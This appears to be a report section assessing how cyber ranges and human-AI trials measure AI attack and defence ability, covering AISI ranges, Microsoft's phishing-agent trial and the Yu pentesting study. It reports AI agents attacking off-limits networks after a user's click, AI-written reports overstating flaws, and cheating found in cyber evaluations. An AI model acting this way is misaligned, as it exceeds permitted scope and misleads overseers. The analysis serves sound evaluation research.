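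The difference that safeguards make between range tests and real attacks is partly temporary. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can withdraw it. If the gap stays about that size, a test with safeguards off gives some idea of what attackers will have the following summer.

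### Ranges with AI defenders

Some researchers have put an AI defender on the range to replace the missing security team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was the first paper to do this, but two accounts of its main result differ. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by 0–55% compared with undefended networks. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work, reports that success rates fell to between 0% and 55%. The first account means that the defender sometimes made no difference, while the second means that at least 45% of attacks always failed.

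The follow-up study used two ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was given one of five profiles, each with instructions to imitate the habits of a particular group of state-backed hackers. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. The 20 experiments covered every combination of range, attacker profile and defender model.

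Each experiment followed the same schedule:

1. The defender began work 30 minutes before the attacker. It changed passwords, added firewall rules and checked how services were configured.
2. The attacker then received an entry point and a set of objectives.
3. Both worked at the same time, and the whole session lasted about six hours. When the defender noticed an intrusion, it could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services.
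4. The researchers counted the run as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the central Windows administration or spread to at least three machines. They counted it as defended if the attacker got no further than a single machine.

All ten attacks on the company range ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost, but none of the ten on the military range did. The attacker's profile and the choice of defender made no difference to this pattern.

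The attackers may have failed on the military range because they ran out of time rather than because of the AI defence. In the earlier research, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to compromise a military range fully, compared with 4 hours for a company range. An attacker with five and a half hours would probably have failed to take over the military network even if the defender had done nothing.

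Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is reasonable evidence that these attackers were stuck, but it doesn't show that the defender stopped them. To show that, the researchers would need runs of the same length on the same range without a defender. A similar comparison on Crate, using a do-nothing defender, revealed that an attacker was broken.

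In 8 of the 10 runs on the company range, the attackers took over one of the defender's security tools and used it against the network, although no profile included instructions to do this. Adding defensive software to a range therefore doesn't always make the attack harder, since a badly protected tool gives attackers another target.

Both ranges came from a commercial provider whose staff helped write the study, and Alias Robotics sells AI security products. Both companies therefore have an interest in showing that AI attackers are dangerous and AI defenders are needed. The bigger problem is that the study used only one range of each type. The two differed in many ways, so the results don't show why the military network was harder or whether other military networks would be too.

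### Whether an AI defender is a fair stand-in for a human one

An AI defender on a range has advantages over a human security team. It reads every alert at any hour and can act on one within moments. It can also lock an account without disrupting anyone, because no one on the range needs the account for real work, as a surgeon in a hospital might. On Crate, where shutting down or isolating machines counted against a defender, several automated defenders did worse than one that did nothing. A study that counts only compromised machines does not measure the disruption a defender causes.

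Companies don't give their own AI tools this much freedom. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, a range whose AI defender is allowed to do anything is harder to attack than a real network with the same AI tool.

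The AI defender in these studies had only half an hour on the network before the attack. A human team may have spent years learning what is normal on its network, and can call a colleague to ask whether a strange login was theirs. The AI defender may also overlook the same things as the attacker when both run on the same model, as they did in half of the experiments.

Human teams are not a fixed standard either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests by the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, on two real organisations. Its human red teams gained the highest level of control in both. One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other detected nothing and so did no better than an AI defender that missed every attack.

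AI defenders are more useful for comparing attackers than for predicting what would happen at a particular company. Testers can give ten attackers the same opponent under the same rules, which no human team could do without getting tired or learning from the earlier rounds. To predict what would happen at a company, testers would have to run some of the same attacks against human teams and compare the outcomes.

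### Real software without planted flaws

A planted flaw guarantees that a range has a solution, but it also makes the network weaker than its owner would knowingly leave it. Irregular tests models on 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no planned attack route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
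|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to a perfect score on Zero Energy. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's own experts saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so success against hardened targets seems to depend on the target and on how the test is run.

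The difficulty labels in the first column did not predict much. Only the "elite" challenges were clearly harder for both models. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the medium or hard ones. Experts are apparently not very good at guessing which challenges will be hard for an AI model. That is a reason to be careful with AISI's estimate of 20 human hours for The Last Ones, and it may be why Zero Energy was beaten so much sooner than its builders expected.

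A test on real software can still be unrealistic. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get through that layer.

Planted flaws can also be realistic, because many real attacks use known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and said none of the weaknesses involved were new. For a company that is behind with its updates, The Last Ones may be a better guide to the danger than Zero Energy.

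If a range has no planted route, testers also can't tell whether the models are too weak or the network has no way in until somebody succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are informative only because the Astra models showed that a way in existed.

### Why a range loses value once models solve it

A test can distinguish two models only if at least one of them sometimes fails. A model with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in all 12 runs about 54% of the time, so a score of 12 out of 12 can't distinguish it from a model that never fails, and a better model can't score higher. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models or track trends.

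Ranges can go from unsolved to solved very quickly because a long attack multiplies small differences in reliability. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and that a model has the same chance of succeeding at each:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

These figures are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry them. But a modest gain in reliability can take a model from almost always failing a range to almost always completing it. The range's scores are then informative for only a short period. Zero Energy had no such period with the models AISI tried, since each either always failed or always succeeded.

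A solved range also becomes less trustworthy if descriptions of it reach the models' training data. A full score may then partly reflect memory, as OpenAI feared with GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the drop may come from the new flaws being harder, but the old score clearly no longer predicted performance on them.

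Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a range has an intended route, staff can compare the model's route with it. Zero Energy had no intended route, so it is harder to tell clever hacking from exploiting a flaw in the test, and the router error could reasonably count as either.

When every new model solves a range, the range still shows that each model can do at least that much, but people deciding whether to release a model can no longer use it as reassurance that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Replacing the range takes months. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took an afternoon.

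Old ranges still have some uses. The Last Ones still distinguished between weaker models after Mythos Preview completed it. In AISI's comparison of open-weight models, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. Time and cost can also distinguish between models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

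A range that an attacker always solves is also a good place to test defences. Zero Energy has automatic detection but no human responders yet. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes it over in 12 of 12 runs under those conditions, AISI could add a security team, repeat the runs and count how many attacks still succeed. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

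## What experiments with human operators show and miss

An AI tool that does well alone on a range may still help its users less than expected, or make them worse at their jobs. Researchers can test this by giving the tool to some people but not others and comparing their results. In such experiments with security analysts, professional attackers and beginners, people with the tools have usually done better. But the participants know they are in an experiment, and it ends after a few hours or days. Both facts can change how people treat an alarm, a tool or a rule.

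### Analysts with automation tools on a Navy range

The US Navy funded AI ATAC 3, a competition in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested commercial products with working analysts on a cyber range. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022) report in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* that 24 people tried six products for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), which gather data about an alarm from several systems and carry out routine steps automatically. Twenty-one participants came from four Navy security operations centers and three from the laboratory. They investigated intrusion alarms, suspicious files and computers with odd traffic, with and without the products. Each time, they followed the same written procedures and recorded their findings in a ticket.

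Four of the six tools clearly shortened investigations, and none lengthened them. Sorting a suspicious file took about 15 minutes by hand and almost no time with a tool. But the tickets were less complete and accurate with each tool than without any, which a test of speed alone would not have shown. The tools filled in some fields in one investigation and left the same fields blank in the next, and analysts apparently trusted the tools to have filled them in properly.

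The analysts' ratings of the tools would not have helped much either, because they had a slightly negative correlation with performance. The tool they liked best produced poor tickets and mediocre times, while the fastest tool got middling ratings. The competition had nevertheless used such ratings to choose its finalists. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (2021), operators rated 11 tools from overviews supplied by the vendors. That round may have eliminated tools that analysts would have worked well with.

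Before the test, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature, but afterwards several worried that the tools automated too much. One asked for a chance to review tickets before they were closed.

The researchers also tested the tools without the analysts and with the range's internet connection cut. One tool finished and warned about the failed queries. Three stalled, one never started, and one finished with a wrong result. The wrong result is probably the most dangerous of these failures, because an analyst would have no obvious reason to check it.

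Vendors had only 13 working days to prepare, the last seven of them on the range. Both tools that saved no time had trouble taking in data from other systems, which a longer set-up might have fixed. The products are also old by now, but one finding has lasted: the tools that rank first for speed, quality and popularity can all be different.

### Microsoft's trials of its own assistants

Microsoft has run randomised trials of its own security products, and the results favour the company. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports an early one, in which 181 freelance administrators did troubleshooting tasks with simulated data from a small organisation. Those with Microsoft's Copilot were about 35% more accurate and needed about 30% less time. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on security incidents, in which an assistant improved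 the quality of novices' work by 35% but that of professionals by only 7%. Both experiments used models long out of date.

The more informative trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested an AI agent that sorts emails reported as suspicious by employees. Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the suspicious emails at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but was not told that an AI had chosen it.

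The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono had to create some. He took a real phishing email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious", and added a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue contained one such email and one harmless email that the agent had supposedly flagged. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who had no AI:

| What the agent had decided | Correct judgements with the verdict | Correct judgements without AI |
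|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless email, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email, wrongly flagged | 46% | 52% |

The second row directly measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement over one's own evidence. Analysts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared attacks when they saw the agent's verdict and 17% when they didn't. Each analyst judged only one such email, so the true difference could be between about 12 and 46 percentage points, but it's very unlikely to be zero. Analysts did not defer in the same way when the agent flagged an email. Those with the agent spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. The differences in the first and last rows could be due to chance.

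Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes such emails without showing them to anyone. But the same figures also support having analysts review them. Of 100 attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdict would still catch about 54, while Microsoft's product would catch none. Whether catching those 54 is worth the time depends on how many harmless emails the analysts would also have to read.

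Microsoft's headline figure, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assumes that nobody reviews the emails the agent clears and that the agent makes no mistakes. The multiple falls to 3.1 if the agent catches 80% of attacks, 80% of its flags are right and 20% of emails are malicious. Analysts would then catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% without AI. Bono treats this as no loss of protection because the difference isn't statistically significant, but a real loss could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

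### Professional attackers and decoys

The Tularosa study is still one of the best experiments on people attacking a network, although the defence it tested used decoys and no AI. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the work of 123 professional red teamers. Each had a day to explore a copy of the same simulated network of 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. About half of the copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. About half of the participants were warned that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

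One measure of progress was the use of EternalBlue, a famous Windows attack that worked on several of the real machines. Detection software counted attempts on those machines, and the researchers searched recordings of the participants' screens for messages that an attack had succeeded:

| Condition | Average number of alerts per participant | Success messages in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 235 |
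| No decoys, warning | 3.82 | 95 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.90 | 93 |
| Decoys and warning | 0.87 | 107 |

Decoys slowed the attackers, and combining decoys with a warning reduced attempts the most. The differences in success messages could be due to chance. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender watching those alarms would have had time to respond.

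Some participants saw deception where there was none. One, whose network had no decoys, reported spending most of the day on false trails and described the network as "filled with deception". Overall, however, a warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although it had worked in the team's pilot studies on an operational network. Ferguson-Walter and her co-authors attribute the difference to the simulated network, which they think was too tidy. Real networks have mistakes, odd policies and careless users, any of which a suspicious attacker could take for a trap.

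### People attacking with language models

Early evidence suggested that AI did little for inexperienced attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI study in which 157 people of different skill levels attempted a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. With AI, the completion rate for the easiest full attack was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models' safeguards partly explain these results, since half of the people with AI had requests refused.

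The finding was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models available in April 2026. It solved each one in less than an hour with simple instructions, for under $20 in total. The participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves, whereas the agent typed the commands itself, so a novice's lack of skill was no longer an obstacle.

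The most detailed trial with agents, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to break into its systems. The researchers paired them by experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap Chinese model. Participants had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network and were given a list of the parts they were allowed to touch. The researchers also ran the AI once by itself.

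| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked or scanned something off limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

People with AI found almost three times as much as people without it, but the best individual score, 158, came from someone without AI. The AI alone had more findings than the average person with AI, yet it never got past the outer part of the network. One participant told the AI to leave an application where it was making no progress and return to another, which led to the internal network. The AI working alone stayed with the first application. A stronger model might not have needed the help, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the much harder Zero Energy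 range without any.

All 20 participants who used AI told it the permitted scope at the start, yet 15 still ended up outside it, though four people accounted for 87% of the 505 violations. In one run, the AI suggested an off-limits network as a possible next target and the participant selected it. The AI treated the selection as permission and continued even after recognising that the network was not on the original list. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope technically, for instance with a gateway that blocks forbidden addresses.

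The extra findings also made more work for reviewers, who had to check 411 claims from the people with AI and 139 from those without it. They rejected about a quarter of the AI group's claims and a fifth of the other group's. Some AI-written reports described a suspected flaw as a successful takeover or attributed a real flaw to the wrong machine.

A test on one network is limited evidence of how large these gains are. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two of the people without AI got in through a gateway that none of the AI users managed to exploit. If the application had been properly secured, the AI users might have had no advantage in reaching the internal network.

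Hacking competitions offer bigger samples but less control. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports figures from Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions. In November 2025, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Only one team, a human one, finished all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI finished 32. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* adds that AI helped mid-career players most on challenges of medium difficulty.

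These ratios may partly reflect who uses AI. At another Hack The Box event in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had brought AI agents, but those teams might well have ranked near the top anyway. Skill also affects how much people benefit from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts at a live event gave the AI more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019), a paper on the Tularosa study, argues that such competitions are not enough to measure human performance and thinking.

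### Plans made by AI and by people

In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (2026), Sarjakivi and Moilanen compared AI-written defence plans with those of the 17 blue teams in the 2025 Locked Shields exercise. They built five AI agents of increasing complexity and ran each on three models. Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise scored the plans.

The best plan, from an agent running on GPT-5, scored 7 out of 10, and the experts fully approved of its choice of what to defend first. The most complex agent, which tried to improve that plan by simulating the battle, lost part of the list of things to defend. The agents were also poor at deciding how many people were needed, proposing teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Some reduction might be good advice, since the more successful teams in the exercise were 23% smaller than average,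 but those teams were still far bigger than the ones the agents proposed.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen's experiment shows that experienced commanders consider some AI plans a useful draft. It can't really support their conclusion that AI agents improve planning, because the experts never scored a human plan. The human teams' plans were not available, so the researchers inferred the teams' main decisions from reports written after the exercise. The experts saw only the best of three answers from each combination of agent and model, and nobody tried to carry out the AI plans.

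The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments gave military operators AI planning tools, mostly for air and space battles. Smith (2026), in *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*, reports that the tools in the third experiment produced several workable plans in seconds, while traditional methods took minutes. The operators became more confident in the AI during the experiment. This is a good sign only if the plans were good, and Smith reports no measure of their quality.

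### How people in a test differ from people at work

All of these experiments leave out some of the conditions of ordinary work. Researchers have measured only a few of the effects in cybersecurity, and the rest of the argument relies on older research in other fields:

| Difference from ordinary work | Measured in cybersecurity | Carried over from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expect an attack | In attackers warned of deception, but not in defenders | Little needed |
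| Attacks are frequent | No | Radar watching, baggage screening, reading medical scans |
| Sessions are short | Not over weeks or months | Pilots with autopilots, operators of automated plants |
| Mistakes have no consequences | No, though researchers often suspect an effect | Training simulators |
| Participants differ from the staff on duty | Yes for skill, no for tiredness | Night shifts in medicine |
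| People approve few actions | Over-reliance on one email tool, but not the effect of volume | Alarms in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms |

A person who expects an attack looks harder for one and reads ambiguous signs differently. In the Tularosa study, professionals who were given a single sentence about possible deception ran into their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who were not, apparently because they went looking for the trick. In the pilot studies, a more specific warning about decoys had made people slower at first. The wording of an exercise briefing could therefore shift the results in either direction.

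Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues report in *The Tularosa Study* that even the unwarned participants knew in advance that the event would measure the effectiveness of defensive software and that researchers would monitor them. An equivalent experiment on defenders would compare analysts who know that a red team is coming with analysts who don't, but none of the trials described here made that comparison.

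Attacks are also far more common in tests than in live use. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Most of the evidence for this comes from work with radar screens, luggage X-rays and medical scans. In Bono's trial, one email in five was malicious, compared with about one in eight in Microsoft's own sample of reported emails. He recalculated his results for other rates but assumed that analysts would judge each kind of email equally well at any rate, which would be wrong if attention falls when attacks are rare.

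Nobody has run the proper experiment because it would take too much of analysts' time. Suppose the hospitals wanted to know how analysts treat alarms when one in 1,000 is a real attack. At one minute per alarm, each analyst would have to work for almost 17 hours to see a single attack, and Bono needed about 50 analysts in each group to measure automation bias even roughly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes but does not run a smaller trial, with 25 university participants and 15 practitioners, that would at least combine a high volume of alarms with the risk of missing an attack.

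Short sessions can make a tool look worse than it is, because people are still learning to use it and vendors are still fixing it. They can also make it look better, because people have no time to become complacent. Research on pilots and plant operators suggests that someone who has used a reliable tool for months may stop checking it. In the DASH experiment, operators' trust was still rising when the sessions ended. More than half of the Tularosa participants said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer, so limiting them to a single day may also have changed how patiently they attacked.

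Mistakes on a range do no damage, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that this made some of their participants less cautious. The forbidden machines in the trial by Yu and colleagues also belonged to nobody. But the lack of consequences can't fully explain why so many people with AI broke the rules, because it applied equally to the people without AI, and only two of them did.

Researchers can give participants some reason to avoid errors by paying for accuracy, but the payment then influences what they do. Bono gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Ignoring the bonus for speed, an analyst would score highest by calling an email malicious whenever it had more than a 20% chance of being so. That may be why analysts without AI flagged 35% of the harmless emails. In a real job, an analyst who did that would soon get complaints from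 colleagues about missing mail.

The choice of participants can change the result a lot. Given the earlier gains from an assistant, 35% for novices and 7% for professionals, a trial with equal numbers of each would show an average gain of 21%, while a department where one analyst in ten is a novice would gain about 10%. Skill is fairly easy to adjust for, but motivation is harder. Bridges and colleagues saw wide differences in effort among their Navy participants and couldn't tell whether the same people worked that way on an ordinary shift. None of these trials tested anyone at the end of a run of night shifts.

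Tests may differ most from daily work in how often people must approve an AI system's actions. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 20 people approved actions 193 times over eight hours, or about ten times each. If an AI tool requested permission 300 times in an eight-hour shift, the analyst would have to respond every 96 seconds on average, on top of other work. People would probably start to approve routine requests without reading them, and a dangerous request might look just like a routine one.

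Bono's analysts missed almost half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, under conditions that should have kept them careful. They had only 25 emails to judge, were paid for accuracy, and had read that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Analysts would probably not do better with hundreds of alarms a day and no such reminder, but these trials did not measure how the error rate changes with volume.

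### Whether comparisons between tools still hold

Defenders of such experiments can reply that relative validity is enough, as it may be for a range that only has to rank two tools. If everyone in a trial is unusually alert, that affects people with and without the tool equally, so the difference between the two groups should still be about right. Random assignment to the groups makes this a serious argument.

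It works when a condition affects both groups in the same way, but automation bias affects only people who have a tool. Bono's figures show what this does to the comparison. Suppose analysts review every email, including those the agent has cleared, and that they judge each kind of email as well as they did in his trial:

| Share of attacks the agent flags | Attacks caught by analysts with the agent | Attacks caught by analysts without AI |
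|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 82% |
| 80% | 81% | 82% |
| 60% | 74% | 82% |
| 40% | 68% | 83% |

The agent helps analysts catch more attacks only if it flags more than about 83% of them itself. Microsoft measured its agent's rate internally at about 80%, close to that threshold, which is uncertain because the samples were small. But an AI tool usually catches a larger share of attacks on a range than on a live network, so a trial on a range could show a benefit even if the tool would do harm on the live network. Closer attention from both groups would not correct this.

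The Tularosa team came close to testing this reply directly. In its pilots, a false warning about decoys affected attackers on an operational network. The main study, which was larger and better controlled, also compared people with and without a warning, but on a simulated network, and found no clear effect. The wording of the warning had changed too, so the network may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a buyer who relied on the main study might have rejected a cheap defence that works.

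The comparison can also stop being useful when the technology changes. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues correctly found little difference between people with and without the chatbots of 2025, but that result did not predict what the agents of April 2026 could do for the same people. Outside cybersecurity, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that an AI model's good test scores may not mean it helps its users. In that laboratory trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with a language model (about four people) completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but most people would have expected a bigger one from the models' strong scores on biology tests.

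Some comparisons probably carry over to live use. A tool that looks up a suspicious file automatically will save time in any SOC where the lookup works, however alert the analysts are. The finding that AI leads people out of scope also has some support outside the range. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Among those who mostly gave the AI a whole goal to pursue, 43% listed scope or safety violations among their most common problems, compared with 6% of those who used it only for small pieces of work. These are opinions, and the groups compared differ from those in the experiment, but the results are in the same direction.

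The hospitals could use Bono's method in the supervised trial to test whether their tool's advantage lasts. They would occasionally give analysts a known attack with a false "harmless" verdict and record how many the analysts caught, in the first week and again after several months. A second reviewer would have to be ready to correct each planted error. A fall in the catch rate would suggest complacency, which one-day experiments can't detect.

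## What has been observed when AI joins live exercises

In a live exercise, human attackers and defenders work against each other on the same range, and any AI tool has to function under those conditions. The trials with analysts and professional attackers had only one side present at a time. But organisers run exercises mainly to train people. They rarely set up a comparison group or publish the AI's errors, so most of the evidence is what participants happened to notice.

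### A network sensor at Cyber Yankee

Cashman and colleagues describe the best-documented case, Cyber Yankee 2025, a National Guard exercise on PCTE. For two weeks, more than 300 people on about 1,500 virtual machines rehearsed a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The four blue teams included people from state government, industry and foreign armed forces. In recent years the red team has come mostly from the Marine Reserve.

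The researchers added a prototype AI tool, the Anonymized Network Sensor, which turns network traffic into a form that AI software can analyse cheaply:

1. The network copies passing traffic to a spare port, where the sensor listens. This is called port mirroring.
2. The sensor saves the copied packets in a new file every hour.
3. Another program converts each file into traffic matrices, tables of how much each machine sent to each other machine.
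4. Analysis software can then search these tables for unusual patterns.

The sensor took in about 20 MB of traffic an hour and reduced it to about 6 KB, a factor of more than 3,000. The files are small because they list who sent data to whom but leave out nearly all of the data itself. Years of records are therefore practical to store, but they may not contain enough to detect an attack.

The sensor also handled the traffic easily, on a virtual machine with half the processor cores and an eighth of the memory that the researchers recommend for a full company network. However, the traffic was only 20 MB an hour, or about 45 kilobits per second, which a dial-up modem could carry. The sensor also may not have recorded much of the activity between the red and blue teams, because the researchers placed it in the exercise's development space. The red team tries out its attacks there, and the space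 serves as the template for the blue teams' networks. The researchers suggest putting sensors inside the red and blue networks next time.

The most useful finding was that the sensor lost part of its data because network problems left too few mirrored ports. The researchers call such failures "surprise AI availability events". A monitoring tool can lose data this way even when its own software is working perfectly. If the hospitals' alarm tool stopped receiving data from one building, the analysts would see fewer alarms there and might conclude that all was well.

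Operators also thought of uses that the developers had not considered. The small files could make it practical to keep traffic records on slow satellite links. One operator suggested applying the same analysis to processes running inside a computer and offered a dataset to try it on. Two software representatives were interested in the sensor as a plug-in for their products.

Cashman and colleagues report no attacks detected, no attacks missed and no false alarms. They nevertheless argue that the US military has been slow to adopt AI partly because it lacks flexible test environments, and that exercises like this can partly fill the gap. Their evidence supports a modest version of this claim, since an exercise can show whether a tool installs, receives its data and interests its users, and projects often fail at one of these steps. But operational testing under the Pentagon's manual also examines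 how well the model performs on data its developers have never seen, and Cyber Yankee did not show this.

The researchers could have measured the sensor's accuracy at Cyber Yankee with little effort. A red team can record when it attacked and which machines it used, and they could have compared that log with the sensor's output without disturbing anyone. They also expect exercises to build trust in AI tools, but any trust people gained in this tool at Cyber Yankee was premature because nobody there learned how often it was right.

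### A team of AI agents against student teams

Scores are available from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest for students. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* explains that each team of eight receives the same company network and has to keep services such as email and websites running while professionals attack it. The teams also get ordinary office tasks, such as setting up a new service or writing up the company's security policies.

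Anthropic entered teams made up of its Claude models in 2025, and a larger one reached the national final in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026):

| Event | Place of the AI team | Known differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Regional qualifier, February 2025, 8 hours | 10th of 28 | Red team attacked it less aggressively; Anthropic gave it an outdated tool by mistake |
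| Regional final, March 2025, 16 hours | 6th of 9 | No physical devices to defend, such as security cameras |
| National final, April 2026, two days | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents instead of eight students |

Conditions were more equal by the 2026 season. In *When the Swarm Met the Swarm*, a red-teamer's account of that year's regional final, Qweary (2026) reports that the AI team defended the same systems and received the same office tasks as the students. At the national final, Anthropic's employees gave the agents little help.

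The AI team beat four of the ten student teams there. Even if those ten were a random sample of strong student teams, the AI might be able to beat anywhere from about 12% to 74% of such teams. The teams also faced different attackers. Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, reports that the organisers assigned two to four red-teamers to each blue team. The pair who attacked the AI team relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code and sometimes left it running while they went out for food. Claude was therefore defending partly against Claude, which may have helped either side.

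A ranking can also leave out a lot about how a team performed. Qweary helped attack the student team that finished sixth, one place above the AI, and thought that team was exceptional. When malware that the red team had spread to every team's network went off, only this team still had services running.

The result is probably too low for today's AI, because the best AI attackers have improved enormously since April. No comparable result is available for a newer AI team on defence.

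### NATO's exercises

At Locked Shields 2026, held over two days in April, 16 multinational teams defended the power grid, 5G network, satellites and military systems of a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks. They also handled legal questions, the press and decisions for national leaders. The organiser, CCDCOE, reports that industry and university partners helped build AI into key components of the exercise, but does not say how well the AI worked.

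In a post on the website of the software company Dynatrace, Mauno Pihelgas describes a rehearsal in March. A joint AI research team from the CCDCOE, the Dutch defence academy and the Swiss defence procurement agency explored using AI agents to sort alarms, add background information and prioritise the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and each agent discovered it separately and at a different time. Sharing the first discovery could have let the other agents find it much sooner. Pihelgas gives no figures for how many attacks the agents caught or how many alarms they sorted wrongly.

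*Military-Grade Sovereign AI*, from the vendor Alias Robotics, claims that the company's AI worked 5 to 10 times faster than people at Locked Shields 2026, finishing in 15 to 30 minutes forensic tasks that usually take a senior analyst two to four hours. The company also says the AI supported more than 60 analysts, helped recover a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes, and always acted under human oversight. It does not explain how it measured the human times or how many of the AI's answers were wrong, so buyers have reason to treat these figures as advertising until it publishes its method.

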